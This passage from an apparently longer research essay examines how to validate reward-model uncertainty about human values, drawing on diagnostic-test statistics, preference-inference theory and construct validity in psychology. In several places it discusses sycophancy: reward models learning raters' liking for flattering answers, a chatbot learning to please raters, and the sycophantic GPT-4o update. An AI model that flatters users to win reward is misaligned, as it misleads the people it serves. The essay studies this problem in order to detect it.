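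If both anchors are human ratings, 100,000 pairs would require 400,000 ratings, because each pair contains two responses and each response needs a rating from both anchors. The formula is conservative by design, and a developer who accepts an approximate interval could use far fewer pairs. Collecting more pairs makes the estimate more precise but does not make the anchors more independent.

### When the anchor shares the raters' bias

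Afrin and Shihab mention that correlated anchor errors are harder to deal with, but they don't work out the case that matters most for preference labels. The derivation below uses their method but is not theirs.

Let b be the raters' bias, meaning the amount by which their quick choices overrate a response compared with their considered judgement. A reward model trained on those choices learns the bias too, so its score is q + b + w, where w stands for all its other errors. For an anchor, the developer collects fresh ratings from the same pool. Their value is q + b + ν, where ν is random noise. Subtracting the anchor from the score gives

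(q + b + w) − (q + b + ν) = w − ν.

The bias b cancels out, so if the reward model has learned the raters' habits perfectly and the developer collects enough ratings to average out the noise, the audit detects no error, however large b is.

In the debt example, 60% of the pool chooses the flattering answer, a lead of 0.4 points. A good reward model gives the flattering answer that lead, and fresh ratings confirm it. But after an explanation, 90% of the same raters would choose the corrective answer, a lead of 2.2 points the other way. The model's gap between the two scores is therefore off by 2.6 points, but the audit measures an error of zero.

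Using two anchors doesn't solve the problem, even if one is free of the bias. The table uses four reward models whose individual errors have a variance of 0.25 each, as before, and a bias with a variance of 1.

| Where the bias occurs | True variance of the ensemble's error | Two-anchor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble only | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Ensemble and one anchor | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Ensemble and both anchors | 1.06 | 0.06 |
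| Both anchors only | 0.06 | 1.06 |

When one anchor shares the bias, the product of the two differences is (w − ν₁)(b + w − ν₂). The bias b remains in the second bracket but averages out because nothing in the first bracket is correlated with it. When only the anchors are biased, their error is included in the estimate and makes a nearly accurate ensemble look inaccurate. A developer therefore can't tell whether an estimate of 1.06 comes from error in the ensemble or in the anchors, or whether an estimate of 0.06 comes from a good ensemble or a badly biased one.

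A reward model may also exaggerate its raters' bias, b. If it learns 1.5b and the anchors contain b, the audit detects only the difference, 0.5b. The audit then measures a variance due to bias of 0.25 times the variance of b, which is a ninth of the true value, 2.25 times the variance of b.

Repeated ratings would improve the audit somewhat. A developer could rate the same responses several times with each anchor, measure the anchors' random noise, and subtract it. Any remaining difference between hurried and careful raters would be systematic, which would show that the two groups apply different standards. The developer would still need a reason to prefer one group's standards. In the debt example, there is a good reason to prefer the careful raters' standards, because those raters know about the interest.

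### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a test without a gold standard, meaning a reference test that is always right. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how much they can still learn if they assume the tests' errors are independent. Researchers give two imperfect tests to everyone in two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the disease. In each population, they count how many people test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. This gives three free frequencies per population, or six in total. There are also six unknowns, namely the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test and the share of people who are ill in each population.

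The researchers have as many frequencies as unknowns, so they can solve for all the unknowns, provided that each test has the same error rates in both populations and the two tests' errors are independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that independence means the result of one test should not change what someone expects from another if they already know whether the animal is infected.

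Hui and Walter used data on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, from 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 in a Missouri sanatorium. Without using any confirmed diagnoses, they estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%, and that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease. Bacterial cultures had confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients. Among them, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates.

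The culture mattered because the independence assumption was doubtful in this example. Hui and Walter consider the assumption reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. But two skin tests might both miss a patient whose skin reacts weakly, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) proposes the same method for machine-learning classifiers. To see what could go wrong with a reward model, suppose it serves as one test for bad answers and a hurried rater as the other. Each catches 90% of ordinary bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, and the two tests' errors on these answers are independent of each other. But a fifth of the bad answers are flattering, and both tests treat those as they treat good answers.

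The results are then the same as if the flattering answers were good. Hui and Walter's method would estimate that each test misses 10% of bad answers. Each test actually misses 27%, because it misses 10% of the ordinary bad answers and 95% of the flattering ones. If half of all answers were bad, the method would estimate that 40% were. The equations would fit perfectly, so the researcher would see no sign of the error.

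A third population gives researchers nine frequencies for seven unknowns. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, which evaluates tests for the virus that causes COVID-19, uses a model of this kind with two extra terms for dependence between the tests. In the example with the flattering answers, those terms would not show whether the answers are good, because two solutions would fit all nine frequencies exactly. One has independent tests and counts the flattering answers as good, while the other has dependent tests and counts them as bad. The result would therefore depend on what the researcher assumed beforehand.

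When two tests share errors, a better third test can look worse than it is. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of all bad answers, including the flattering ones, and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If half the answers are bad, an analysis that assumed the three tests err independently would estimate the reviewer's false-alarm rate at 19%, because it would treat the flattering answers as good ones that the reviewer had rejected. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, describes this pattern in medicine. When two observers make dependent errors, both appear more accurate than they are, and a third, independent observer appears less accurate.

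### Values and mistakes that fit the same choices

A developer might try to learn both what people value and how they go wrong from their choices, instead of looking for an unbiased anchor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choices alone aren't enough to separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They assume the observer knows that behaviour perfectly in every situation, so further observation could not help.

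For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function it is given. A rater who picks the flattering answer may therefore value flattery, accuracy or anything else, given a suitable account of how the rater makes decisions.

Most of these accounts are absurd, and scientists usually avoid absurd accounts by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and they show that some absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be. In one, the person values nothing and follows a fixed rule. In another, the person values doing exactly what they do, and so never makes a mistake.

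Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also can't distinguish their values from the exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so does a planner that always aims for the worst outcome, combined with the reward function multiplied by −1, and the program for the second pair is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture that a sensible account of human values and biases is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would reject it. Their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational and that biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant digits from a social security number can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

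A good objection to this part of the argument is that human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated account of values and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. An argument like the original would also imply that simplicity can't lead physicists to the laws of nature, because a bare list of everything that happens would fit the evidence too. But the objection doesn't refute the result about opposite values.

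Hui and Walter's equations also have a mirror-image solution. If one solution fits, so does another in which the ill and the healthy are swapped and both tests are wrong about as often as they were right in the first. Researchers discard the second solution because they already know that the standard test is better than guessing. An observer of human choices can likewise assume that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want.

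Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, because it concerns what counts as acting reasonably and observation alone can't supply it. A very weak assumption is enough to rule out the opposite values, but deciding whether a rater's liking for flattery is one of their values or a mistake requires a stronger one. Even seeing the rater switch to the corrective answer after an explanation doesn't settle the question, because they would make the same two choices if they had valued the praise all along and the explanation had only confused them.

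## Arguments over whether uncertainty about values can be validated at all

Choices alone can't settle what a rater values, and there are at least four views on what this means for validating uncertainty estimates. One is that nobody can validate them. Another is that anyone can, after choosing a target. A third is that researchers could validate them the way psychologists validate tests of anxiety. A fourth is that the estimates don't need validation as long as they improve decisions.

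### Checking one proxy with another

When a model reports 80% confidence in an answer, people can sometimes find out whether the answer was right, but not whether 80% was the right amount of confidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) say they think this lack of a ground truth for uncertainty affects every method. They mainly criticize methods that measure how consistent a language model is with itself, because these miss any error the model makes every time. They exempt ensembles from the criticism about self-consistency, because an ensemble compares separate models.

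Researchers validate uncertainty estimates by checking whether uncertain answers tend to be wrong. For open-ended questions, they determine which answers are wrong using a fallible measure, such as word overlap with a reference answer or a rating from a second language model. Moving the threshold for a correct answer changes which uncertainty method looks best. Chen and colleagues compare this kind of validation to calibrating a spring scale with a rubber band. The objection seems even stronger for values, since held-out labels, gold reward models and second judgements are all proxies.

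The reply is that weather forecasters have no ground truth for uncertainty either, only a record of when it rained. No such record exists for values, and the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose depends on this difference. They want every method to pass tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and working code, before anyone applies it to open-ended text. They also want researchers to split longer texts into separate claims and verify each one. In the debt example, a researcher could verify the claim that the plan clears the debt within a year. Researchers should reject a reward model that is confidently wrong about such claims, but passing would provide little evidence about whether the man is better off with praise.

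Comparing proxies with one another can also reveal errors, even when the true uncertainty is unknown. Chen and colleagues had three methods each pick the 10% of questions in a science quiz about which a model was most uncertain. From the overlaps they report, any two methods shared between 15% and 37% of their picks, compared with the 10% expected by chance. If all three methods are meant to measure the same thing, no two of them can both have 70% of their picks right. So the argument is a good reason to distrust any single proxy, but it doesn't show that comparing several is pointless.

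### Choosing the target first

If the problem is that there is no outcome to check predictions against, a developer can define one. For example, the developer could define the value of an answer about debt as the share of a bank's customers who would choose it after an adviser had explained the interest and given them a week to think. A survey could measure that share with ordinary sampling error, and every calibration test would then apply.

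The psychologist Anne Anastasi defended a strict version of this policy in 1950. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, quote her view that claiming a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation". The policy is attractive here because a claim about the bank's customers could be proved wrong next month, whereas "this estimate tracks uncertainty about values" is too vague to be proved wrong at all.

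But the definition still leaves doubt about whether the target is the right one. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its developer defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. A score could predict arrests perfectly and still misjudge who reoffends if police catch some groups of offenders more often than others.

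The choice of group raises the same doubt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons from many raters doesn't recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on whom the developer sampled and how the model combines their comparisons. Suppose that, on reflection, 90% of one group and 30% of another would choose the corrective debt answer. An equal mix of the two groups gives 60%, and a mix with four people from the first group for every one from the second gives 78%. With enough people, the sampling error on either figure could be under a point, but it wouldn't reflect the 18-point difference caused by the choice of mix.

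Jacobs and Wallach accept that the doubt moves and regard this as progress. They argue that disputes over how to define fairness are disputes about values, and that people should conduct them openly. The people a system affects find it harder to join these disputes when they are hidden in mathematics. This is a persuasive case for open debate, but it doesn't settle how uncertain a reward model should be while the debate continues. A developer could at least check the same estimate against several defensible targets. If it flags the same comparisons under all of them, the choice of target hardly matters. If it doesn't, "low uncertainty" is true only relative to one target, and the developer should name that target.

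### How psychologists manage without a criterion

Psychologists validate tests of anxiety even though no outcome is generally accepted as anxiety itself. In the method Cronbach and Meehl set out, researchers predict what the thing they want to measure should and shouldn't be associated with, then test those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl call the linked predictions a nomological network, and use "construct validity" for the property that the evidence supports. The method doesn't require a perfect criterion, because insisting on one leads to an "infinite frustration" in which each criterion needs a better one to validate it.

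They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense other students consider the person, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the person's thinking. The scores hardly correlate at all with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. None of these findings is a criterion for anxiety, but together they make it much more likely that the test measures anxiety.

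Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added that evidence of validity has to come from agreement between methods that are as different as possible, because agreement between very similar methods shows only reliability. A measure can also be invalid because it correlates too strongly with measures of other traits. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child. Researchers can detect this only if they measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations, in what Campbell and Fiske call a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

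By this standard, an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same labels from different random seeds is close to a single method used five times. The spread of their scores measures reliability, but developers have been treating it as a measure of validity.

The matrix could test a better candidate. Suppose a developer derives a new estimate of value uncertainty from a reward model's internal activity and compares it with a very different measure of the same thing, how often people revise their choices after an explanation. If the new estimate correlates at 0.20 with those revisions and at 0.85 with ordinary ensemble spread, it probably measures the same thing as the spread. The 0.85 alone wouldn't show this, because accurate measures of two different things will correlate if the things themselves do. On the CIFAR-10H photographs, Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between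 an image's true ambiguity and the true size of the model's avoidable error on it.

Machine-learning researchers have started to borrow these methods. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) proposed using the matrix on automatic scores for generated text, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI evaluation as a whole needs them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and tested whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models alike. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they sorted scoring formats into just two groups, graded by a language model or not, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

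The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The correct reply is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Uncertainty estimates could mislead in the same way. If a language model supplies both the estimate and the verdict on whether the answer was good, the two may agree because of traits that language models share.

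Construct validation's weak point is its reliance on theory. Cronbach and Meehl list three readings of a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. When the theory is weak, a defender of the test can always blame it, as *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) warns. Desai and colleagues met this problem with safety benchmarks, which often disagreed even when they were meant to measure the same concept. The benchmarks might have been bad, or the concepts might have had several aspects. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers in psychology follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

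*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also raises a causal objection, since it holds that a measurement is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A bias that all the raters share does not cause disagreement among an ensemble's models. That disagreement might still correlate with value uncertainty, for example if labels happen to be scarce on the topics that raters understand worst, but the correlation would vanish once the developer bought more labels. This objection seems to me close to decisive against ensembles trained on one pool of labels. It is weaker against methods that also use careful judgements, because a shared bias can affect the difference between careful and quick judgements.

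Construct validation does not avoid the dispute about targets either. Cronbach and Meehl say that public validation is impossible unless the people who use a construct accept much the same network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it is invalid.

### Settling for usefulness

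A developer may not care what an uncertainty estimate measures if it helps with a task. Paplhám and colleagues conclude from their regret benchmark that researchers should state the decision an estimate is meant to support instead of appealing to a general idea of ignorance.

Their best evidence comes from choosing which images to label next. They ranked images by true regret, meaning the model's actual avoidable error on each image, which no real method could know. Ranking by simple scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, generally led to better choices, so a crude measure can be more useful for this task than a perfect measure of error. On the DCIC image collections, true regret did about as well as random choice or worse. An image can have a large error and still be so unusual that its label teaches the model little about the others.

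Suppose a developer can send only 5% of comparisons to a careful reviewer. The reviewer overturns 8% of labels when the developer picks comparisons at random and 20% when the developer picks those with the largest ensemble spread. The spread is then useful for choosing which comparisons to review, regardless of what it measures.

This test defines success as "overturned by the reviewer", which makes the reviewer's judgement the target without anyone having defended it. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also looked useful by the measures the company had chosen. The result also doesn't carry over to other uses. A spread that finds 20 errors in 100 might be disastrous as a penalty on rewards, because training would then favour the errors with a small spread. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about counsellors, who need some idea of what a test measures because they have to forecast behaviour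 in situations for which nobody has measured a correlation. A developer releasing a chatbot to new users has the same need. For a fixed use with an agreed standard of success, though, showing usefulness may be enough.

### Predictions that would separate the two kinds of uncertainty

Construct validation is the most promising of these approaches because it specifies what evidence to collect. It requires cases in which uncertainty about values and uncertainty about labels should behave differently. The four predictions below are new proposals, not findings from the literature.

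**More labels from the same raters should shrink uncertainty about labels far more than uncertainty about values.** In the earlier simulation, the standard error of the gap between two rewards was 0.50 with 20 labels on a topic. With 320 labels it would be about 0.125, which is 75% lower. But if uncertainty about a bias that all the raters may share adds an independent standard deviation of 1.5, the total falls only from 1.58 to 1.51, or about 5%. A researcher could test this by randomly varying the number of labels per topic within one pool of raters. An estimate might also stay wide because the researcher fixed its width in advance or because the network is too small to learn. To check for this, the researcher could add labels from informed, unhurried raters, which should reduce real uncertainty about values. Even then, a fall might reflect only the consistency of those labels, since careful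 labels tend to be less noisy.

**New information about consequences should change uncertainty about values but not uncertainty about what uninformed raters will choose.** To test this, a researcher would give the reward model outcome data that the raters don't see, such as how much several hundred people still owed a year after following each kind of plan. The uncertainty could rise as well as fall, because the data might show that people who are praised keep up their repayments for longer. Giving the model irrelevant facts of the same length, as a control, would show whether any extra text changes its uncertainty.

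If the researcher also informs some raters to test whether their choices change as the model predicts, the lesson may change their answers without improving their judgement. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that teaching people a preference model moved their stated preferences towards it. Cronbach and Meehl recall a distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork and coaching that improves only the test score. By analogy, raters who have really learned about interest should notice when it is missing from a new plan. Even so, the result would depend on which consequences somebody chose to report.

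**Uncertainty about values should be high where raters agree for reasons they would disown.** Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm, and a reworded version 0. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Few people would defend such a difference after seeing both versions. To find agreement that depends on reasons raters would disown, a researcher could take comparisons on which nearly all raters agree, remove a suspected cause such as flattery or length while keeping the content, and see where raters stop agreeing. The raters would then see both versions and say whether that feature should count. Uncertainty about values should be higher where they say it shouldn't than where they say it should, as they might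 for a long answer to a request for detail. Uncertainty about labels should be low in both cases. This design can't rule out the effect of embarrassment, since people may disown a liking for flattery that they would keep however long they reflected.

Uncertainty about values should rise as a chatbot learns to please its raters, even while the reward model still predicts their choices well. To test this, a researcher would save the chatbot at several stages of training, collect new quick labels at each stage, and update the reward model with them. Questions with checkable answers would show whether raters were accepting more mistakes, as they did in the timed reading task. Uncertainty could also rise because later responses are unfamiliar, since they look less and less like the early ones. The new labels reduce that problem but don't remove it.

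An ordinary ensemble would probably fail the tests on extra labels and disowned agreement, because more labels of any kind shrink its spread. An estimate that passed all four tests would have much stronger support than one that passed a single test four times. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to success on varied predictions, since a rival explanation that covers one is unlikely to cover the others. The rivals here are noise, selective information, embarrassment and unfamiliarity, and none of them alone would produce all four results. The researcher should also write down beforehand what would count as failure of the estimate, so that nobody can blame a failed test on the theory instead.

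### Would the same doubts rule out thermometers?

Checking one proxy against another can help validate it, as the history of the thermometer shows. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first judged temperature by touch, which is a poor criterion. The height of a mercury column agreed only roughly with touch, but different observers agreed well on the reading, and samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same point each time. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then, scientists trusted the thermometer more than touch, even though agreement with touch had been the first evidence for it.

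Intelligence testing developed in a similar way. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because its scores tended to match teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl could say that if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would trust the score and ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement. People still dispute what these tests measure, but hardly anyone thinks the lack of a perfect criterion makes the question meaningless.

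Pain is a closer comparison, because no instrument measures it directly. Doctors ask patients to rate it, watch how they behave, and see whether painkillers change the rating. The general sceptical argument would also rule out assessing pain this way, so it is too strong in that form. But patients have an authority about their own pain that the man with the debt plan lacks about his plan. He has similar authority about what he would choose once he understood the interest, but less about what would be good for him.

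Two narrower doubts remain despite the comparison with thermometers. First, better thermometers made other regularities neater, but nobody has yet shown that a measure of considered judgement does the same, for example by predicting what people later regret more accurately than their quick choices do. Researchers could fill this gap in the evidence. The second doubt is harder to remove by experiment. Researchers can justify an intelligence test by showing that it predicts success at school, whatever intelligence is, but a measure of values that only predicts choices is just another label predictor. Treating informed choices or later regrets as closer to someone's values requires a normative assumption, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

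Medicine also relies on a normative assumption, that pain is usually bad for the patient, and nobody stops measuring pain because of it. But almost everyone accepts that assumption, whereas people disagree about whether a man should get praise if he still wants it after learning about the interest.
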